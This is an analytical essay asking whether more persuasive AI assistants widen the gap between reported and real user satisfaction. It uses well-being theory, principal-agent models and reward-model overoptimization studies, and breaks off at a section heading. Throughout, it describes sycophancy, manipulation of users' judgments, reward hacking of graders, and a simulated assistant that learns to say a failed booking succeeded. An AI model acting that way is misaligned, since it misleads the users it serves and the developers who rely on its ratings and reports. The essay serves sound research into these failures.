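# Does greater persuasive ability in AI assistants widen the gap between reported and real satisfaction?

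## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, draft text and give advice in conversation. The companies that build them collect users' reactions to the answers (thumbs-up clicks, heart emojis, survey scores) and use those reactions to decide how the next version should behave. An assistant can earn a better reaction by being more useful, or by making the user think better of an answer that did little for them. One worry is that, as assistants grow more capable, their ability to change users' judgment grows faster than their ability to improve users' lives, so that reported satisfaction drifts away from the benefit it is supposed to measure.

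Suppose a user whose career has stalled spends twenty minutes describing her job to an assistant, gets a warm, well-organized plan, and gives the conversation five stars. Three weeks later she has followed some of the plan, but her job, pay and mood haven't changed. This outcome is plausible. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. About three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o said they followed its advice, but two to three weeks later their well-being had improved no more than that of people who had chatted with it about hobbies.

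The five stars are her reported satisfaction, which covers anything a user says or signals about being satisfied. Her real satisfaction is the judgment she would reach if she knew the consequences and the assistant had not influenced that judgment. The gap is reported satisfaction minus real satisfaction, so if she would now give the conversation two stars, her gap is three. The gap can also be negative, as when blunt advice annoys a user on the day but looks very good a year later. A positive gap does not prove that the assistant influenced her judgment, since she might have been just as hopeful about the same plan if it had come from a friend.

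### What "real" could mean

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. How well life is going for the user with the stalled career depends on which theory is applied.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, if the conversation cheered her up, she was better off for as long as the cheer lasted. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine. The machine would give you whatever experiences you valued most, for life, without your knowing that they were artificial. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, and many people agree. An assistant that lifts someone's mood with undeserved praise also provides a good experience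 with a false basis, though to a much smaller degree.

Desire theorists hold that your life goes well when you get what you want. On their view, the conversation did nothing for her, because she wanted a promotion, not the feeling of being promotable. But people sometimes want things out of ignorance. An orphan who has known only a monastery chooses to stay a monk, when he might have lived better as a gardener outside it. Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have with full information. John Rawls imagined a mathematician who knows all her options and still wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her. Others respond by listing things, such as knowledge and friendship, that are good for people whether or not they want them. The usual complaint about such lists is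 that they are elitist, and it has some force here, because a developer with a list would be grading its users' lives against its own idea of a good one.

The working definition of real satisfaction leaves this dispute open. Among philosophical theories, it most closely resembles Wayne Sumner's account of welfare as "authentic happiness", which *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) describes and criticizes. For Sumner, a person's welfare depends on her own satisfaction, provided that it does not rest on false beliefs about the parts of life she cares about and is not the product of things like coercion or indoctrination. The standard example of satisfaction that rests on false beliefs is a businessman who dies content, unaware that his wife was unfaithful, his children were after favours and his partner was embezzling from the firm. The working definition borrows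 both conditions, in the phrases "once she knew the consequences" and "without the assistant's influence".

The working definition also inherits the problems of Sumner's theory. Petersen objects that a person may make several informed judgments at different later times, and that the theory gives no way to decide which one has authority. The user may regret the advice after three weeks and be glad of it after a year. Petersen also imagines a victim who is terrified of being killed with a gun that turns out to be a toy. The terror rested on a false belief, so on Sumner's theory it did not lower the victim's welfare at the time, which is hard to accept. Comfort raises the same problem, because someone who was cheerful for three weeks because of hollow praise did have three cheerful weeks. The working definition lets her decide, looking back, whether they count.

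Nobody can observe this judgment directly, because that would require rerunning the user's life without the assistant's influence on her opinion. Researchers use substitutes instead, and these fit different theories of well-being. A hedonist would prefer a mood questionnaire at follow-up, while a desire theorist would check whether she got the job.

### How reports shape an assistant

Developers train a language model first on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses against a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. When the ratings come from human judgments, or from a model of those judgments, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

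People cannot rate every response that training requires, so developers usually train a reward model, a second model that learns from a sample of human choices to predict which answers people prefer. Training then uses the reward model's score in place of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the score that training increases, from the gold reward, which represents what the developers actually want but which nobody can observe outside an experiment.

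Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The mildest form of it needs no cunning from the model. Suppose the proxy score $\hat{X}$ equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, where both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Then the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X}=\hat{x}] = \hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

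If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, an answer that scores 2 has a true quality of 1 on average, and an answer that scores 6 has a true quality of 3. The shortfall triples from 1 to 3, even though the higher-scoring answer is better on average. In more severe forms of Goodhart's law, the gold reward stalls or falls as the proxy climbs. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization.

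Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user. Luettgau and colleagues graded it on five criteria: excessive agreement, flattery, failure to challenge the user, putting what the user wants to hear above accuracy, and seeking approval. A well-known case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

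### Four premises

The claim that capability widens the gap rests on four premises, and each can be tested without the others.

1. Developers optimize assistants on users' reports.
2. Reports can rise through improvement, which makes the user's situation better, or through influence, which changes the user's judgment without a matching change in the situation.
3. Growing capability makes influence cheaper faster than it makes improvement cheaper.
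4. Users and competing companies correct the difference too weakly.

It is well documented that companies optimize AI assistants for reported satisfaction. OpenAI's April 2025 update included a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a "Love" reaction (a heart emoji), then trained a chat model partly on that prediction. At the heaviest weight they tried for that prediction, Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test while the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. They call the reactions a practical proxy and do not claim to optimize users' true satisfaction.

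Still, reports are only one of the things companies optimize for. Meta's training kept separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI believes that its main reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check until the update weakened it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) ranks whether users did what they came to do above how much time they spent, though the company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. So the premise is true to a degree that depends on how much weight reports carry relative to everything else.

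An assistant can gain from influencing users only if some of them reward things that do not benefit them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons to think some do: people like validation, they rate an answer before its harms appear, and they cannot see everything the assistant did. In one of their simulations, an assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails out of the user's sight. Training on the simulated user's approval teaches the assistant to say that the booking went through, which is easy, whereas repairing the booking may be impossible. But they also expect a significant fraction of real users, in conversations that resemble therapy, to prefer a difficult truth to validation of something they know is bad for them.

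Reported satisfaction may also rise without improvement or influence. Meta's most heavily optimized model began to say "bye" about four times as often as the baseline, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat. That probably raised the number of hearts without changing people's lives or what they thought of their lives.

The claim depends mainly on the premise that, as models advance, the effort needed to get a good rating falls more for influencing users than for improving their outcomes. Persuasive capability is how far a model can shift people's beliefs, attitudes or judgments through conversation. The premise is easy to test badly, because evidence that newer models are more persuasive doesn't establish it when they are also better at tasks such as finding bugs and reading contracts. One reason to expect the premise to hold is that persuasion takes place entirely inside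 the conversation, minutes before the rating, while a better career depends on employers whom the assistant cannot reach. The reason to doubt it is that many tasks show their result at once. If the user is about to run the code, writing code that works may well be the easiest way to get a good rating.

A model's ability to persuade is also different from how often it uses that ability. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. It measures a model's manipulative efficacy (the outcomes for the people it talks to) separately from its propensity (the manipulative behaviour itself). A model could be very persuasive and seldom manipulate anyone. Greater ability would widen the gap only if something led the model to use it regularly, and the obvious candidate is training on users' reports of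 satisfaction.

The GPT-4o episode is mixed evidence about correction. OpenAI acted quickly. It finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday. But the fault was glaring, and the small-scale user tests before launch had still looked good. A user who never learns that the advice was poor has no reason to complain, and a more honest competitor gains customers only if they can tell that it is more honest.

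### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Reports and reality drift apart" can mean that the gap grows, that influence makes up a larger share of the report, or that users' lives get worse. None of these implies another. The figures below show changes in satisfaction, in points, compared with having no assistant. In this invented example, the user would judge her situation correctly if she weren't influenced, so the gap equals the effect of influence.

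| Assistant | Improvement | Influence (the gap) | Change in report | Influence's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | +10 | +2 | +12 | 17% |
| Better at both | +30 | +6 | +36 | 17% |
| Influence grows faster | +12 | +6 | +18 | 33% |
| Influence replaces help | −4 | +16 | +12 | more than all of it |

The model that is better at both has three times the early model's gap, and its users are much better off. When influence grows faster, its share of the report doubles, but users still gain a little. Users' lives get worse only in the bottom row. The report rises there by the same 12 points as with the early model, so a developer who looked only at ratings could not tell the two apart. Lives can also get worse without any gap, if an assistant gives bad advice and users promptly rate it lower.

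Making influence easier most directly affects the share of what assistants do that is influence rather than help. The gap can widen even if that share stays the same, if assistants do more of both. For users' lives to get worse, influence must also displace help or do damage itself. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rose before it fell, so a widening gap alone is not evidence of harm.

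Persuasion can also narrow the gap. A user's gap is the error she would have made anyway plus any shift the assistant causes, and the two can cancel. Suppose a user is convinced that one rejected application has ended her career. She rates her satisfaction with her career at 20 out of 100, when with full knowledge she would rate it at 60. The assistant goes through the evidence with her, and her rating rises to 55. Her situation has not changed, so this counts as influence, and it has cut the size of the gap from 40 points to 5. Accurate persuasion can also narrow the gap by lowering a report, as when an assistant talks someone out of a business plan that was going to fail. But that user may not give the assistant a high rating, and an assistant trained on such ratings would then learn to do less of this kind of persuasion.

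## When a system gains more from influence than from improvement

Training on users' reports of satisfaction favours whatever raises those reports with the least effort. How much of the increase comes from influence depends on how much effort influence takes compared with improvement. This comparison can be made exact with a simple mathematical model of the kind economists use to study bonuses and piece rates.

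### Two ways to raise a report

Suppose that a user's report is $q + m$, where $q$ is the improvement in her situation and $m$ is the influence on her judgment. Training gives the assistant a reward of $w$ for each unit of report. Improvement costs $c_q q^2/2$ and influence costs $c_m m^2/2$, so each further unit of either is harder to get than the last. These costs stand for anything that makes a behaviour hard for training to reach or keep, such as the computation it takes or the penalties it draws from a separate reward for accuracy. Training then favours the $q$ and $m$ that maximize

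$$w(q+m) - \frac{c_q q^2}{2} - \frac{c_m m^2}{2}$$

An extra unit of report brings in $w$ however it comes about. It costs $c_q q$ if it comes from improvement and $c_m m$ if it comes from influence. At the maximum both of these equal $w$, so

$$q = \frac{w}{c_q}, \qquad m = \frac{w}{c_m}$$

The assistant doesn't have to calculate any of this. Training only has to keep the behaviours that score well for what they cost.

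If influence does the user no harm, her real satisfaction is $q$ and the gap is $m$. Influence's share of the report is

$$\frac{m}{q+m} = \frac{c_q}{c_q + c_m}$$

The reward $w$ has dropped out. A company that puts more weight on reports gets more help and more influence in the same proportions, so the gap widens while the share stays put. Only a change in relative costs moves the share. With $w = 1$ and some invented costs:

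| | $c_q$ | $c_m$ | Improvement | Influence (the gap) | Report | Influence's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting costs | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Both costs halve | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Influence gets cheaper faster | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 44% |

When improvement and influence both become half as difficult, the gap doubles, but so does the improvement. When the difficulty of influence falls faster, the gap quadruples and the share more than doubles. The user is still better off than at the start, with an improvement of 1.25 instead of 1.

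She ends up worse off only if something else goes wrong. Suppose each unit of influence lowers her real satisfaction by 0.5 units, perhaps because she acts on advice she trusts too much, so that her real satisfaction is $q - 0.5m$. It starts at 0.875 and falls to 0.75 after influence becomes easier faster than improvement does. Her reported satisfaction rises from 1.25 to 2.25 over the same change, so a developer who watched only the reports would see an 80% gain.

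Harmful influence alone is not enough to produce this result. If improvement and influence each take half as much effort, real satisfaction doubles to 1.75, even after counting the harm. Even when the effort needed for influence falls faster, improvement rises by 0.25 and influence by 0.75, so the user is worse off only if each unit of influence does more than a third of a unit of harm.

This result also depends on the harm not affecting the user's report. If she felt the harm before she rated the conversation, a unit of influence would add only 0.5 to her report, and training would favour half as much influence. Her real satisfaction would then rise slightly, from about 0.94 to 1.

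The upper limit of a rating scale, such as five stars, can itself cause harm. Suppose that reported satisfaction cannot exceed 1.25. Training then favours the easiest way to reach that limit, and if influence becomes easier faster than improvement does, the easiest way includes less improvement. Improvement falls from 1 to 0.69 and influence rises from 0.25 to 0.56. The user's rating stays the same, but she is worse off even if the influence does no harm.

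The changes in the table are smooth because of the assumption that each further unit is harder to get than the last. If each unit took the same effort as the last, training would favour only the easier route, and a small change in the effort either route required could switch an assistant from pure help to pure influence.

None of this algebra shows that capability does lower $c_m$ faster than $c_q$. That is an empirical claim.

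### Tasks that compete for effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. One example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill tested material instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a bonus for scores draws effort away from creative teaching if drilling makes it harder, but encourages both if drilling makes it easier. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. This is close to pure influence because it raised the scores without teaching the students anything.

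The costs in the table do not interact. Adding a term $kqm$ to the total cost makes help and influence compete, because each unit of influence then raises the cost of improvement. With $k = 0.5$ and no harm, the uneven fall in costs raises influence from 0.13 to 0.55 and lowers improvement from 0.93 to 0.91. Improvement falls because the added influence more than offsets the drop in improvement's own cost. Real conversations sometimes work this way, since an answer has limited room and a paragraph of praise may take the place of a correction. But help and influence can also go together, as when a clear explanation of why a treatment works informs a patient and persuades him to keep taking it.

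Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the incentive. In their example of a home-remodelling contractor, the owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful. If care is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for speed. They add in a footnote that when a worker can manipulate the measure, the best incentive balances the waste from manipulation against the real work the incentive produces.

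The same balance is easy to find in the two-cost model. Take a developer who wants to maximize real satisfaction minus the costs. If influence has share $s$ and each unit of it does harm $h$, the best weight on reports is

$$w^* = 1 - (1+h)s$$

With $h = 0.5$, this falls from 0.70 at the start to 0.33 after influence has become easier at a faster rate than improvement. So a developer should rely less on reports as influence becomes easier relative to improvement. This is harder to do with an assistant than with a contractor. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, but a developer that stopped rewarding reports would need another training signal, such as whether the code runs.

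Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI training. They prove that if evaluation misses some aspects of quality, and training responds at least partly to the evaluation, the assistant puts too little effort into the missed aspects. They also prove that as an assistant gets more tools, evaluation covers a shrinking fraction of quality unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. This is because any two tools can interact, so evaluators have to check every pair.

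Those proofs assume the assistant cannot affect the evaluation. Wang and Huang offer only conjectures for the case where it can. They suggest that below some level of capability, the assistant would put all its effort into the task, because effort there still brings such large gains. Above that level, it would put some effort into producing work that is harder to judge, and further gains in capability may then leave the people it works for worse off. They have not shown that this threshold exists in general. The two-cost model has no threshold, because a very small amount of influence takes almost no effort and training always favours a little of it. A threshold would appear if influence required a minimum effort to have any effect, for example if flattery had to be quite skilled before it worked at all.

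In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a much bleaker result from stronger assumptions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a machine optimizes a score that omits at least one of them, and all the attributes draw on the same limited resources. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the machine can always raise the score a little by moving resources away from omitted attributes. They also give the conditions under which the person's losses can be arbitrarily large, provided the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

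One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. If it optimizes only revenue and engagement, each rises to about 7.1, the other two fall to zero, and the total ends at 14.1. The total rises before it falls, so early results look good.

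The score for an assistant trained on reports also omits things, such as whether the user's opinion of the advice is accurate. But the theorem applies only when the omitted things compete for resources with the scored ones and the score never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who keeps revising the score as the state of the world changes can end up better off. OpenAI did something like this, though only after release, when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

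### Influence that lasts

In the two-cost model, influence affects only one rating. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies influence that persists. It extends the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions so that the reward for an action depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

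In their simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings add up to zero after two steps and 800 after ten. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him and keep him converted.

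Lasting influence has the same effect on $m$ as a fall in $c_m$. If influence from one conversation raises four ratings instead of one, then $m = 4w/c_m$, which equals 1 at the starting value of $c_m = 4$. The assistant would produce the same amount of influence if $c_m$ fell to 1 and the influence raised only one rating. Improvement can also last, as when someone learns to write a better job application and benefits for years. If both kinds of effect last equally long, the share doesn't change.

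Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would fix this case, because the system would then leave him alone. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would have the system keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and a therapy chatbot built on it would encourage whatever unhealthy patterns of thought a patient arrived with. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts when preferences change. All of them either permit undesirable influence or are so cautious that in many situations the best policy is to do nothing.

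Such influence is a problem for any measurement of the gap. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up truly satisfied with fast food. By her final judgment, there is no gap. The working definition of real satisfaction excludes that judgment because the assistant produced it, but nothing in the mathematics justifies the exclusion, since the same numbers could describe a patient whom a good therapist has persuaded to enjoy exercise.

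### Users who expect to be influenced

Bob and Alice never take into account that the system is influencing them. An economist would object that people do take this into account, and that the gap between reported and real satisfaction disappears when they do.

Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns is the standard illustration. A manager's output depends on her ability, her effort and luck. Employers see only the output and pay her for the ability they infer from it, so she works harder to look more able. Employers expect this, subtract the effort they think she made, and get her ability right on average. She works hard anyway, because if she slacked off they would subtract effort she hadn't made and underrate her. Economists call this signal jamming. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in the model and found that its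 results stay qualitatively the same.

Now suppose the user, like the employers, expects an amount of influence $\hat{m}$ and subtracts it. Her report is then $q + m - \hat{m}$, and the gap is $m - \hat{m}$. One more unit of influence still adds one unit to the report, so training favours as much influence as before. But if her expectation is correct, the gap is zero however easy influence has become. If she is used to an influence of 0.25 and it rises to 1, the gap is 0.75 at first and vanishes once she has adjusted. If the assistant then stopped influencing her, she would still subtract 1 and underrate it by that amount, so stopping would lower its rating even though its influence no longer misled her.

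Holmström's employers can cancel out the extra effort because it adds the same amount every time. An assistant can also choose which evidence a user sees. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this kind of influence with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The investigation that wins him the most convictions always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. The judge then sees evidence of guilt in 60% of cases ($0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7$). Half of those defendants are guilty, which just meets her threshold, so she convicts them all.

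Her beliefs are right on average. She thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60% of cases and impossible in the rest, which averages 30%. Bayes' rule guarantees this for anyone who understands how the sender chooses the evidence. A user who reported the probability that an answer was good would therefore show no gap on average. But a thumbs-up is a yes-or-no decision, like a conviction. If 30% of answers are good and users click whenever an answer is at least as likely to be good as bad, an assistant could get approval for 60% of its answers without misleading users on average.

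So rational users can produce a gap if the rating scale is coarse enough. But the gap is limited, since no amount of persuasive skill raises approval above 60% in this example. It also shrinks as assistants become very good. If 80% of answers are good, users approve of everything by default, and the gap is at most 20 points.

Unlike an assistant, the prosecutor must commit to an investigation before he knows the result. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that AI advisers usually see the relevant facts first and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. Economists call such communication cheap talk. In the standard model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the adviser wants the user to choose a number somewhat above it. If the adviser's bias is 0.01, it can credibly tell the user which of seven ranges the truth falls in. If the bias is 0.12, it can convey only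 whether the truth is above or below 0.26, and the user chooses 0.63 or 0.13 accordingly. Her choices still average 0.5, as the truth does, but the adviser's bias leaves her with less detailed information. Whether a trained model really lacks commitment is debatable, because its weights fix how it responds but users can't inspect them.

On a fine-grained scale, a lasting average gap requires some users to expect too little influence. If a fifth of users are naive and expect none, while the rest discount correctly, an influence of 1 leaves an average gap of 0.2. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found that when an audience may be naive, senders inflate their messages, which biases the audience's actions. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* showed that the amount of inflation depends on the cost of lying, which corresponds to $c_m$ here.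 *Verification Required* (2026) reports a similar pattern among language models playing sender and receiver. Fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply when lying carried no penalty, while a rule of honest disclosure mostly replaced fabrication with omission.

Users can also be wrong in the other direction. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds that a receiver who overestimates how often the sender shares his interests ends up worse off, while one who underestimates it benefits at the sender's expense.

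Users who aren't naive may still be slow to catch up. Suppose that influence grows by $g$ each month and that users correct a fraction $\lambda$ of their error each month. The gap then settles at

$$m - \hat{m} = \frac{g}{\lambda}$$

If influence grows by 0.1 a month and users correct a quarter of their error each month, the gap levels off at 0.4. Steady growth in influence therefore produces a steady gap between reports and reality, which keeps widening only if the growth speeds up or users learn more slowly. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sketch a similar model, in which sycophancy distorts choices only when users are naive about it or when it exceeds what they are used to. Their experiment with 1,500 people broadly fits the model.

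How fast users learn depends on what they can observe. The user with the stalled career would have to notice that the plan had failed, and then blame the advice rather than the job market. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who get no such feedback and can detect sycophancy only from the conversation. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. Some fraction of the time, it picks whatever evidence best supports the opinion she just stated, and may invent it. When the chatbot did this every time, half of the users who didn't suspect it became at least 99% sure of a falsehood.

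Users who knew the chatbot's strategy and only had to estimate how often the chatbot used it did far better. On average, they learned how sycophantic it was and discounted what it told them. A few still became sure of something false, and when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, this happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. By Bayes' rule, a user who starts at even odds and reasons correctly will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Such cases are therefore rare, but among a billion users there could still be millions of them.

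Once the chatbot's rate of sycophancy passed about 60%, further increases misled fewer of these informed users, because the sycophancy became obvious. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made matters worse for them, because they found a biased selection of facts harder to spot than fabrications. A more capable assistant might be better at selecting facts this way, and users would then learn more slowly just as influencing them became easier.

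## What reward-model experiments say about optimization and model size

The two-cost model leaves open whether influence gets easier faster than improvement does as assistants become more capable. Experiments with reward models address part of that question because researchers can measure both the proxy and the gold reward in a laboratory. They can also separate three things that "capability" can mean: how strongly training optimizes the proxy, how large the reward model is, and how large the assistant is. Stronger optimization increases the difference between proxy and gold reward, while a larger reward model usually reduces it. The evidence on the assistant's size matters most for the claim, but it is mixed.

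### A simulated judge

Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive because it takes new ratings at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and tested them on the other 10%. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

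The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, an unchanged language model writes $n$ answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is used. Reinforcement learning changes the language model.

Either way, the answers drift from what the original model would have written. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

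Here $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimization. If the original model gives each of eight answers equally often and the optimized model always gives the same one, the KL divergence is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward followed a simple curve for each method:

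$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly it bends back down. Both differ between the two methods, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to get the same effect.

To illustrate the shape with invented coefficients, suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, and that the proxy score rises as $1.2d$.

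| Answers to choose from ($n$) | KL | $d$ | Gold reward | Proxy score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.42 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 2.28 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 2.92 | 1.7 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 3.80 | 2.6 |

The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Between 1,000 and 60,000 answers, the proxy score rises by 30% while the gold reward falls by 7%. The gap between the two is already growing long before the peak, while the answers are still getting better.

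Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$. It still predicted the gold reward well when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$.

Scores on individual questions are more erratic than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" among 10 answers and a muddled sentence about a tornado among 100. The tornado sentence had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 compared with 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 compared with 0.48).

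### Four kinds of failure

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves with a taxonomy of Goodhart's law by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which has four variants.

- **Regressional:** the mild case of a proxy that equals the gold reward plus normally distributed noise, where the gold reward falls short of the proxy but never declines.
- **Extremal:** a pattern that holds for ordinary answers breaks down for unusual ones. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, yet get worse once they are longer than anything in it.
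- **Causal:** the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** the model being trained actively manipulates the proxy.

Simple noise cannot explain the fall in gold reward, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart effects. They expected no adversarial failure because they thought their models were too weak for it, but they warned that their curves might stop holding once models became strong enough.

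An assistant can come to influence users through any of the four kinds of failure. For example, if confident answers are usually right, users will tend to reward confidence, and training will then make wrong answers sound confident too. This is causal failure, and it requires no persuasive skill. Persuasive ability matters most for adversarial failure, the only kind these experiments left out.

### Larger models did not exploit the proxy more

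Gao and colleagues compared policies (the models being optimized) with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimization. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The results were similar with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. If greater capability led to more exploitation of the proxy's weaknesses, the larger policy should have peaked sooner or shown a wider gap.

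This result counts against the claim, and Gao and colleagues call it contrary to intuition. They suggest that optimization mostly reweights answers the original model could already give, and that a larger policy starts with a better collection of them. With best-of-$n$, for example, the policy isn't trained on the proxy, so its size can matter only through the answers it already tends to write.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison beyond two policy sizes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. During training, a cheap language model, GPT-4o-mini, marked which rubric items each answer satisfied. Three much stronger models checked its marks but had no effect on training.

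Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the items for which the policy had just started to earn credit and measured the share that all three strong judges rejected. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training. For the two larger policies, it also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. All three policies ended with similar scores from the cheap grader, but the larger ones earned higher scores from the strong judges, so the gap between the two scores was, if anything, smaller for the larger policies. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they could have missed modest differences between sizes.

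The grader's quality mattered far more than the policy's size. When a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the medical answers during training, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not trend upward.

Some evidence even favours larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a model with 1 billion parameters began to deteriorate almost at once. A model with 6.9 billion parameters was less prone to overoptimization, and under one of the three methods it showed little or none. The smallest model also relied more on answer length, a crude sign of quality. But in these methods the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy comes with a better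 reward model, and the experiment does not show which of the two helped.

None of these policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Every policy tested was also able to exploit the flaws, which may matter more than size. A 7-billion-parameter model can already mention a topic without making the precise point that the rubric asks for.

### Flaws that only larger agents exploited

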